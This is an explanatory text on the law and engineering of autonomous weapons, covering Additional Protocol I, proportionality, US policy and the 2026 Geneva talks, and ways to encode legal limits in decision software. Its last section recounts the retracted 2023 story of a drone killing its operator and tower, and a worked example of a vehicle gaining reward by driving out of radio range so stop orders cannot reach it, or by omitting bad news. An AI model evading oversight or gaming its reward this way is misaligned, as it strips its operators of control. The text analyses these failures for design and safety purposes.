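A weapon raises all of the hard legal questions, most of which an unarmed ambulance avoids. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States is not a party, but it accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

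Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A farmhouse may therefore qualify while soldiers are inside and no longer qualify once they have left.

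When there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that it understood the rule to apply only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption. A revision that month instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

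The presumption of civilian status forbids attacking a person on a small chance that they are a fighter, however much the commander stands to lose by holding back. Engineers would otherwise naturally weigh the harm from each kind of error. The officer on the river, for example, should evacuate even at a 2% chance of a flood, because a late response is much worse than a needless one. But a 2% chance that someone is a fighter leaves overwhelming doubt about their status. A supplier's claim of 99% accuracy doesn't remove that doubt, since only 9% of the alarms from such a system were right when real threats were rare.

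Proportionality applies even when the objective is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule concerns what the attackers could expect beforehand, so the outcome alone doesn't determine whether they broke it.

The precautions in Article 57 require armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do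 not permit it.

Article 41 prohibits attacks on people who are out of action, or *hors de combat*. It covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as captured, clearly intending to surrender, or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Article 40 also prohibits ordering that there be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter.

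Each rule has a part that a machine can check and a part that needs a person:

| Rule | A machine can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether a position lies inside a no-go area that people have marked | Whether a building's use has changed, or whether somebody is taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Doubt | Whether its own confidence is below a set threshold | How much doubt the law allows, and whether the confidence figure is believable |
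| Proportionality | Whether a time limit or a cap on expected harm still holds | Whether the expected harm is excessive |
| Precautions | Whether a warning went out, and how old the map data are | What else was feasible |
| People out of action | Whether a known emblem is visible | Whether someone is trying to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight |

The checks in the middle column depend on records that people keep. If the records on the school in Minab were out of date, as Bloomberg's sources said, a machine that respected every marked no-go area would still not have protected the school.

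### Can a machine compute proportionality?

Proportionality is the most debated of these judgements. In *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), a Lieber Institute review of Christian's book on machine learning, US Army lawyer Benjamin Zeskind gives several reasons to doubt that a program could judge proportionality.

One reason is that the rule compares unlike things. A program would need an estimate of civilian harm $H$, a measure of military advantage $A$, and some test such as

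$H \le vA$

where $v$ is a rate of exchange, like the weight $w$ in the hospital vehicle's formula. The surgeon could choose $w$, because the minutes and the jolts both affected the same patient. No treaty supplies $v$, and $A$ does not even have a unit. The American law of war manual, as Zeskind quotes it, calls the weighing "difficult and subjective". It explains that states kept the word "proportionality" out of their treaties because it could wrongly suggest a precise comparison.

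Another reason is that proportionality depends on context. Zeskind points out that two attacks can be alike in every observable fact, yet one is proportionate and the other excessive because of information that nobody could see on the battlefield. For example, a bridge that the enemy must cross tonight has great military value. If the two sides signed a ceasefire at noon, the bridge has almost none, but it would look the same on camera. The commander's intent is part of this context, and it may change every day through a phone call or a line in an email.

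The standard also depends on human judgment. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal proposed that the relative values given to military advantage and civilian harm must be those of a "reasonable military commander". The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the same case differently, but it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

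These reasons are not equally good. The need to compare unlike things is a weak objection by itself, because programs trade minutes against jolts all the time and people have no better unit for military advantage. The greater difficulty is that nobody has the authority to set $v$, and that except in clear cases there are no agreed answers against which to test the program. Engineers could therefore probably build and test a program that recognises the clear cases. The staff could partly solve the problem of context by telling the machine about the ceasefire, but they would have to realise that it matters, and the message would have to arrive.

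A model trained on thousands of past decisions might predict quite well what most commanders would say. But the legal test is what a reasonable commander would decide, and the usual practice in some past campaign may have been unreasonable. Article 57 also places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", however accurate their software is. So a machine might produce a useful estimate, but a person has to adopt the conclusion and answer for it.

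### Limits set in advance, and refusals

A common reply is that people judge proportionality beforehand and turn that judgement into limits, so the machine only applies the limits and need not compute proportionality itself.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces used a number like this to determine who made the judgement about a strike, not whether the harm was excessive. Air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians, Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* in July 2003. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved.

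A cap that a machine applies by itself has to do more, and it can fail when the facts change. Suppose the commander and the legal adviser decide at noon that an objective is important enough to justify a risk to at most two civilians. At 3 p.m. the enemy abandons it. The cap still permits harm to two civilians, but any harm would now be excessive because there is no military advantage to weigh against it. Only a cap of zero stays proportionate whatever happens to the advantage. Any other cap needs an early expiry time and somebody who will withdraw it when the plan changes. It also needs a limit on total harm, because using a cap of two forty times would permit harm to eighty civilians.

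In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes limits that fit this reasoning. It would restrict the types of target and the duration, scale and area of operation, and would allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. People would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it. The limits on time and area can be checked with a clock and a map. It is much harder to check that no civilians are present, and people have to establish this beforehand and then make sure it stays true.

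Zeskind asks at what point such restrictions would remove the reason for building the weapon. The answer depends on the weapon's purpose. A ship's missile defence would lose little of its usefulness, since it works for short periods against objects that hardly resemble anything civilian, but a weapon meant to move around a city for days would lose most of it.

Another reply is that the machine could pass doubtful cases to a person. This follows a precautionary principle that Zeskind takes from the book's author, Brian Christian: systems should lean against irreversible or high-impact actions when they are uncertain. But the machine must then be able to detect when its classifications are doubtful. Suppose a search drone classifies 1,000 images and gets 20 wrong. It marks 50 images as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 errors. A person who checks those 50 can correct the 18, but the other two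 are among the 950 images that were not marked. The Patriot's classification of the Tornado was an error of this kind, since the display did not mark it as doubtful. A designer therefore needs to know how many errors go unmarked, which an average accuracy score does not show.

Holding fire can also be dangerous. If an interceptor does not engage a missile falling towards a town, people there may die, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the machine does when its assessment is uncertain and no human responds.

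The two replies work best together, and when the weapon operates briefly, in a small area that people have checked, against objects that are hard to mistake. In other conditions, a person again has to judge whether the harm would be excessive, with the same problems of time and information that the Patriot crews faced.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. The United States has required such reviews since 1974, although it is not a party to the treaty.

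Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully, such as when a soldier shoots a prisoner with an ordinary rifle.

Unlike a rifle, an autonomous system may behave differently a year after its review, because its supplier sends new software or because it learns while in use. Its performance can also change when the software stays the same, as the flood sensors' did when the river froze. Lundgren and Wood write that a system that learns in real time and may alter its own program almost certainly could not undergo the testing required to field it lawfully. Engineers can avoid that problem by freezing the software before each mission, so that any learning happens between missions and reviewers can examine the result.

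When a commander changes a setting, the system may behave in ways that the reviewer never examined. A reviewer who approved the hospital vehicle with $w$ at 1, for example, did not see it drive onto the weak bridge with $w$ at 4. Five settings with ten positions each give 100,000 combinations, so nobody will test them all. The reviewer can instead approve a range for each setting and require the legal limits to hold at every point in it.

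### What Directive 3000.09 requires

An American designer's most detailed duties come from Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Because the directive is department policy rather than a statute, it belongs with orders from higher authority, and the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

Its best-known requirement is to allow for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. A person does not have to approve each engagement, and the appropriate level of judgement may differ between a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a village.

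The directive also requires senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that target objects such as missiles to defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. That exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery defending a base, despite the shoot-downs of 2003.

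Developers must show through testing that the system works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The system must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. It must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. Its controls must show the system's state and be understandable to trained operators.

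### The presidential order and the defence bill

These duties could change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The 90 days he allowed for updating Directive 3000.09 ended in September.

In the same week, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to write much of the directive into law. It finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June and approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Arms Control Association describes the draft as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons while specifying some of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control if something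 failed. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets.

The draft would also put the existing senior review into statute and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work against adaptive enemies, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few staff to do the testing.

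Several senators wanted further restrictions. Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out. Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set design and safety requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Mark Kelly succeeded in adding a provision to keep human authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) still found important gaps in the protection of civilians.

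The committee's rules were not yet law in December. On 8 December the U.S. House of Representatives produced its text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its titles on procurement and research include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned vessels, but not the committee's general rules, which could become law only through another part of the act. Until Congress decides whether to enact the rules, a designer can use them as a sensible specification but should not treat them as law.

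### May a supplier forbid a lawful use?

A contract can add limits that come neither from the law nor from the chain of command. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave an ultimatum to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

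The department argues that legislators, courts and accountable officials decide what the armed forces may do. A company that adds its own prohibitions gives its executives a veto over lawful operations, even though they are unelected and will not be held responsible for a lost battle. Commanders also have to know what their software will do, and a force that buys from a dozen suppliers could face a different list of forbidden uses from each.

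On the other side, a seller may normally decline work it thinks its product is unfit for, and the maker often knows the product's weaknesses best. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The law may also lag behind the technology, so a use may be lawful only because no legislature has considered it. When the department calls a use lawful, its own lawyers have usually decided that it is.

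Part of this disagreement can be tested. If a supplier says its model is too unreliable for a task, the department can ask for the evidence and run its own trials. No trial can settle the objection to mass surveillance, which concerns what a government should do even with perfect software. For a commander, though, either restriction works like an order from above, because nobody can renegotiate a contract during a mission. The designer should therefore make sure the commander knows about the restriction before including the machine in a plan.

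### The case for a ban, and the replies

Some people think no arrangement of limits is enough and that states should ban such weapons. The ICRC (2026) supports a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, jointly called for prohibitions and restrictions in August, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

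The legal argument against autonomous weapons that target people comes mainly from Article 41. In its August working paper, the ICRC warned that such weapons would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants and might violate the ban on denying quarter. A soldier who wants to surrender has to make someone understand that, perhaps with an improvised gesture, and there may be no one watching. The ICRC also fears that the weapons would spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

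One moral argument is that a machine that kills a person reduces human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", in the words of an ICRC expert. Other arguments concern accountability. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) argue that it makes no sense to hold a weapon responsible for its actions. They add that complex systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain, which makes it harder to hold a person responsible.

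Opponents of a ban reply that some autonomous weapons save lives. The ICRC itself gives the example of warships' missile defences, which generally work in controlled environments against clearly defined military objects. This is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC's two-tier proposal would not prohibit weapons like these.

Another reply is that human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, as Ramos's account of shooting the wrong people shows, and that fear and anger don't distort a machine's decisions. If a machine recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, the argument from Article 41 would be much weaker. But human error isn't evidence that a machine would do better. Someone would have to show that in realistic tests with people who surrender in unexpected ways. The moral argument would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes,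 because it is about who decides. People who reject it usually think that the victim's interest is in not dying, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

A ban would also be hard to define and verify. Lundgren and Wood criticise the definition that the UN expert group agreed in 2026, which covers systems capable of engaging a target without human intervention "in a way that results in loss of life". A missile interceptor meets that description if its debris can fall on a town. Verification may be harder still, because an inspector cannot tell from examining a drone such as the Altius how its operators will use it. States would therefore be less confident that others would comply, though they could still punish violations they learned of.

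The ICRC (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Article 52 also allows attacks on objects that are military by use, such as a farmhouse with soldiers inside, but the status of these objects can change within hours. Under the ICRC's rule, a machine would no longer have to detect such changes. The rule would solve only part of the problem, because a tank's crew may still be trying to surrender.

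### The outcome in Geneva

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended their review conference on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties decide by consensus, so opposition from a few military powers was enough to block the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

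The parties instead asked the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Three days later, Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*).

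New rules specific to autonomous weapons are unlikely before the end of 2028, and by then a system that enters development now may be close to fielding. In the meantime, Additional Protocol I and customary law apply, which nobody in Geneva disputed. The ICRC argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. Without them, a designer can reduce the risk of a redesign by building in limits on area, duration and type of target that headquarters can tighten later without replacing the machine.

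## Writing intent and law into one decision model

An autonomous weapon can take only one action at a time, so the same program has to handle both the limits that nobody on a mission may break and the priorities that a commander changes by the hour. Engineers can combine the two if the program applies them in separate steps. It first removes every action that breaks a limit, then scores the remaining actions using weights set by the commander and takes the highest-scoring one.

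### Remove the forbidden actions, then score the rest

Suppose an evacuation vehicle has three routes to the field hospital. Each has a travel time and an exposure score, which is higher the more easily an enemy could see the vehicle. Route A crosses a zone that headquarters has put off limits.

| Route | Minutes | Exposure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | Off limits |
| B | 18 | 10 | Permitted |
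| C | 14 | 25 | Permitted |

The vehicle looks for the action $a$ with the lowest cost:

$\min_{a \in F} \; w_t\,t(a) + w_e\,e(a)$

Here $t(a)$ is the time, $e(a)$ is the exposure, and $w_t$ and $w_e$ are the weights that the commander sets. $F$ is the set of permitted actions, meaning those that satisfy every constraint:

$F = \{a : g_1(a) \le 0, \dots, g_n(a) \le 0\}$

Each $g$ measures how far an action breaks one rule. If vehicles must stay 500 metres from a school, $g$ can be 500 minus the shortest distance in metres between the route and the school. A route that passes at 600 metres gives −100 and stays in the set, while one that passes at 450 metres gives 50 and is removed.

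The common alternative keeps every action in the competition and adds a penalty for breaking a rule:

$\min_{a} \; w_t\,t(a) + w_e\,e(a) + \lambda v(a)$

In this formula $v(a)$ is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 5, the costs are:

| Time weight | Exposure weight | A | B | C | Choice with penalty | Choice with constraint |
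|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 21 | 20 | 19 | C | C |
| 2 | 0.2 | 31 | 38 | 33 | A | C |
| 2 | 0.4 | 37 | 40 | 38 | A | C |
| 1 | 0.6 | 33 | 24 | 29 | B | B |

In the first row, the two methods give the same result, so a test with these weights would not reveal any problem. In the second, the commander has doubled the time weight because the patient is getting worse, and the penalty no longer keeps the vehicle out of the forbidden zone. With a constraint, the program never scores A and chooses C.

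The third row is more worrying because the commander's priorities are the same as in the first: one point of exposure still counts as much as a fifth of a minute. But somebody has doubled both weights, perhaps to fit a new display, and left the penalty at 5, so the vehicle takes the forbidden route. If a constraint replaced the penalty, doubling both weights would not change the route, because only the ratio between them would matter.

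The constraint still leaves the commander a real choice. In the last row the commander puts concealment first, and the vehicle takes B. The vehicle switches from C to B when the exposure weight exceeds 4/15 (about 0.27) of the time weight.

### Would a very large penalty do?

A penalty larger than 5 could keep the vehicle off route A. Route A beats C only when the penalty is less than $4w_t - 5w_e$. With an exposure weight of 0.2, a penalty of 1,000 would keep the vehicle off A until the time weight passed about 250. If the software limits how high the commander can set each weight, then on this map a large enough penalty gives the same choice as a constraint.

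A penalty of 1,000 might not keep the vehicle out of the forbidden zone on another map. If the only permitted route took three hours longer than the forbidden one, a time weight of 6 would be enough to overcome the penalty. The engineer would have to recalculate the penalty for every map and every range of weights, and nobody would notice a mistake until the vehicle entered the zone.

Penalties are still right for preferences that the commander is willing to trade off. For example, a wish to avoid the main road where possible belongs in the score. If engineers turn every such wish into a constraint, they may leave the vehicle with no permitted route.

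### Limits on probability, and when to ask a person

Often the machine cannot be sure whether an action would break a rule. The designer can then put a cap on the probability:

$P(a \text{ breaks rule } j) \le \alpha_j$

Suppose route C runs along the edge of the forbidden zone, and errors in the vehicle's position give it a 3% chance of straying inside. If the cap is 1%, C is ruled out and the vehicle takes B. The penalty of 5 would add only 0.15 to C's score, because 3% of 5 is 0.15. With weights of 1 and 0.2, C would still win with the lower score, 19.15 to B's 20.

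Headquarters should set $\alpha_j$, the acceptable chance of entering a zone, with its legal adviser rather than leave it to the engineer alone, because the number is part of the order that created the zone. They also have to say whether it applies to each trip or to the whole operation. If each trip carries an independent 1% risk, a hundred trips carry a 63% risk of at least one breach. To keep the risk for the whole operation at 1%, each trip's risk would need to be capped at about 0.01%.

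*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) similarly criticises existing systems that enforce ethical rules on robots for judging only single actions or short plans. It proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has deviated from what is acceptable, which people could audit while the machine operates. For the evacuation vehicle, such a total could show that twenty individually acceptable detours had taken it far closer to the zone than anyone intended.

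The probability is also only an estimate, and it may be a poor one. A vehicle that has driven a road 500 times has a much better basis for a figure of 1% than one that has never seen it. The program should therefore compare a range with the cap:

- If the whole range is below the cap, for example 0.1% to 0.6%, the route stays in.
- If the whole range is above it, for example 2% to 5%, the route drops out.
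- If the range crosses the cap, for example 0.3% to 4%, the machine refers the question to a person.

A useful referral describes the uncertainty and the drawback of the alternative, for example that the map of the zone's edge is three weeks old and that route B takes four minutes longer. The person can then supply a missing fact, perhaps by asking a soldier at the edge of the zone where the markers are, but the referral doesn't give them authority to waive the rule. If nobody answers in time, the vehicle treats C as forbidden and takes B.

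### When no permitted option remains

Suppose the flood closes routes B and C, leaving only A. With a penalty, the vehicle takes A however large the penalty is. A constraint rules out A too, so the set $F$ is empty. The vehicle should then stop and report, and it should never relax a limit by itself.

The specification has to state explicitly that the program may not loosen a limit when it finds no solution. Engineers who write control software often let a program loosen a constraint slightly so that it always returns an answer. That is sensible for controlling a building's temperature, but in the vehicle it would turn a limit into a preference when the limit matters most.

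The report should state which rule removed each route and who, if anyone, can change that rule. Brigade headquarters can lift its own order about the zone, perhaps within a minute. If the obstacle is a legal prohibition or a weak bridge, nobody can remove it by radio, and the commander knows at once to look for a boat.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A patient may drown if the vehicle stops on a flooding road, so it must stop only at places that the designers and the commander have chosen. Before the vehicle enters each stretch of road, the program should check that the vehicle can still reach one of these places without breaking a limit. If it can't, the vehicle should not enter.

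### Arkin's governor and adaptor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed an early version of this construction at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out.

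The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "a medical facility is nearby". It then compares any proposed use of force with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the action if it breaches any of them. If nothing forbids the action, the governor checks whether the rules of engagement require it, and blocks it if they don't. It optimises only the actions that pass both checks, aiming to minimise civilian harm. When it blocks an action, it shows the operator which constraint caused the block and requests another plan from the planning software.

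As in the route example, the program applies prohibitions before it optimises. The last step is the weakest because it requires the program to judge proportionality. Arkin and his team tested the prototype in simulation.

A second component, the "ethical adaptor", cuts the robot's authority after something goes wrong. It keeps a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they point out that the robot feels nothing. The number rises when an action causes more harm than estimated beforehand, or when people criticise what the robot did. It cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Each time the number passes a threshold, the adaptor disables more of the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it disables them all until people have reviewed the mission, although the robot can continue with work such as reconnaissance. Operators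 may be able to override this ban if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

The same idea could apply to an unarmed vehicle. After one serious misjudgement it might lose permission to leave the road, and after a second it might need a remote driver. The vehicle would lose authority without anyone having to notice the pattern and intervene during a busy operation.

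But the adaptor has a flaw similar to the problem with penalties. It multiplies each increase by a factor that can be smaller for more important missions. Suppose a misjudgement is worth 60 points and the vehicle loses its off-road permission at 40. On an ordinary trip with a factor of 0.75, the number rises by 45 and the vehicle loses the permission. On an urgent trip with a factor of 0.5, the number rises by only 30 and the vehicle keeps the permission. Urgency doesn't improve the vehicle's judgement, so a designer who copies the adaptor should leave this factor out.

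More recent projects apply the governor to other machines. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a learned estimate of risk with explicit rule checks for a robot arm. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports tests on a humanoid rehabilitation robot, in which a separate subsystem enforced ethical rules and added negligible running time. So speed is probably not the main obstacle, at least when there are few rules and their conditions are easy to check.

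### Explicit goal functions

Another approach puts everything people value into one explicit formula, called a goal function. Heijnen and colleagues list goal functions as one possible method, alongside fixed rules, predefined behaviour and learning from data that people select. They think the right method depends on the system and its context, and they want people to revise it throughout the system's life. An explicit formula helps with revision because officers, lawyers and politicians can see the weights and argue about them before the machine uses them.

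A goal function works only if its designers include everything that matters and weight it correctly. Anything they forget has a weight of zero. They also have to assign a weight to breaking a rule, which brings back the problem of penalties.

Many formulas score only results, but the law also restricts methods. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the term "consequentialist" for a reward function that depends only on the outcome and not on how the machine brought it about. An ambulance marked with the red cross may not deliver ammunition, even if the delivery harms nobody and everyone arrives safely. A formula based only on who arrived, and when, would give this trip the same score as a lawful one with the same result.

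The same paper assumes that designers' true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the machine always works from an approximation. An approximate goal function does much less damage when it only ranks actions that are already permitted, as in the route example.

### Directives written in advance

A machine that may lose contact needs its limits and priorities before it leaves. Kate Devitt proposes that commanders write them in an "advance control directive", based on patients' care directives. A team that includes the commander, legal advisers, engineers and simulation experts works through possible situations in a simulator. It slows down very fast operations, such as the defence of a computer network, and speeds up slow ones, such as a long underwater patrol, so that people can consider each decision at a comfortable pace.

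The resulting document describes the machine, the conditions in which it can work, the missions it may carry out and the legal obligations that apply. It states the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It also covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the machine must keep. The machine may not deviate from the actions the document authorises.

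One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a directive for robots that enter underground tunnels to find miners and help rescue them. Suppose the directive lets a robot enter any tunnel where the gas level is below a set limit, and has it search the nearest chambers first. The gas limit is a constraint and the search order is a preference. If the robot detects tapping behind a thin wall and nothing in the directive allows it to break walls, it has to leave the wall alone, although a human rescuer might have broken through. Devitt would hold commanders responsible for failures to act as well as actions, so the team should have discussed this situation in advance.

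The medical precedent is discouraging. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some patients, including people with dementia. Illness changes quickly, and people find it very hard to discuss all the possibilities in enough depth. She replies that a commander can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that the machine's goals won't change. This is a good reason to start with narrow tasks, but it doesn't help much with a machine that has to operate for days in a city, where circumstances may change as fast as a patient's condition.

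Warships offer a more encouraging precedent. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how crews prepare Aegis, a combat system that can run partly or fully automatically. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and prepares several packages of settings. The captain can then activate the package that suits the situation. Commanders of evacuation vehicles could do the same, with one package for a stable patient and another for a patient who is bleeding. The packages would have different weights but the same legal constraints.

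### Orders as machine-readable legal instruments

A written directive still has to be translated into code, and the translation can go wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the order and the code one document. A planner drafts a mission plan in the usual military format and pairs a paragraph with a rule that a computer can evaluate. The rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the machine must give. When an officer approves the plan, a cryptographic signature records who set its limits.

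Before the machine acts, the software returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or escalate to a named person. For especially serious acts, the plan can require separate approval from several officers. The machine also records each verdict, so that an inquiry can find out which version of which order applied.

The paper illustrates this with an imaginary search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where the radio link is likely to fail. A dedicated onboard chip checks every manoeuvre against the plan and blocks any that falls outside it, with or without a link. When contact returns, the drone sends back its records and receives any order to stop.

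The drone's authority ends at the limits set in the plan, so it can't continue indefinitely without contact. But while it is out of contact, it can't learn that headquarters has cancelled the mission. If its authority lasts six hours and headquarters cancels the mission after one, the drone may continue for another five. The commander therefore has to choose a period long enough to be useful and short enough that an outdated order does little harm.

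Blycha and colleagues would also turn the commander's intent into clauses, which would capture parts of it, such as a deadline or a preference for concealment. But a clause is another order, and the lieutenant in the flooded village had no order to find boats. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

The four designs would respond differently if routes B and C closed while the radio was dead:

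| Design | What it assumes | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Governor (Arkin and colleagues) | Its sensors describe the situation correctly | Blocks A and asks the planning software for another plan |
| Goal function | Everything that matters has the right price | Takes A, unless waiting scores better |
| Advance control directive (Devitt) | People foresaw the situation | Follows the entry for blocked routes, if somebody wrote one |
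| Machine-readable order (Blycha and colleagues) | A computer can test each rule's condition | Refuses A, and stops acting under the plan when its authority runs out |

A designer can combine a directive that supplies the rules, a governor that enforces them, and a goal function that ranks the options the rules permit.

### The drone that turned on its operator

A well-known story from 2023 shows how a badly written objective could make a machine act against its supervisors. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference about a drone that earned points for destroying air defence sites but needed permission from a human operator, who sometimes refused. In his story, the drone killed the operator. When its trainers deducted points for this, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

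None of this happened. C4ISRNET's *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton said he had misspoken and the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence for the original version. The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and an unarmed example shows why.

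Suppose an evacuation vehicle loses one point for every minute a trip takes, and a medic may order it to stop for ten minutes to treat the patient. Engineers add a 50-point penalty for ignoring such an order. The road takes 20 minutes, so the vehicle loses 30 points on a trip with one stop. A valley with no radio reception takes 24 minutes, and the vehicle loses only 24 points there because the order to stop never arrives. The vehicle therefore takes the valley, and it receives no penalty because it has not ignored an order.

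This can happen only if the machine can discover that losing contact improves its score, either by trial and error in training or by using a model of what the medic does. A simple route planner that uses only distances would not discover this, but a more capable system might.

A penalty for entering the valley would repeat the trainers' mistake in the story, because the machine might find another dead spot. A better remedy is to let the vehicle move only while it keeps receiving a signal to continue, so that it gains nothing by losing contact. In Hamilton's story, the drone could apparently proceed unless it was told not to, which is why destroying the tower helped it. The drawback of requiring a signal is that an enemy who jams the radio can stop the vehicle. A commander might reasonably accept that risk for a weapon but not for an ambulance.

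Active permission doesn't remove every bad incentive. A machine could still learn to get permission by leaving bad news out of its reports, so the person who gives permission needs another source of information.

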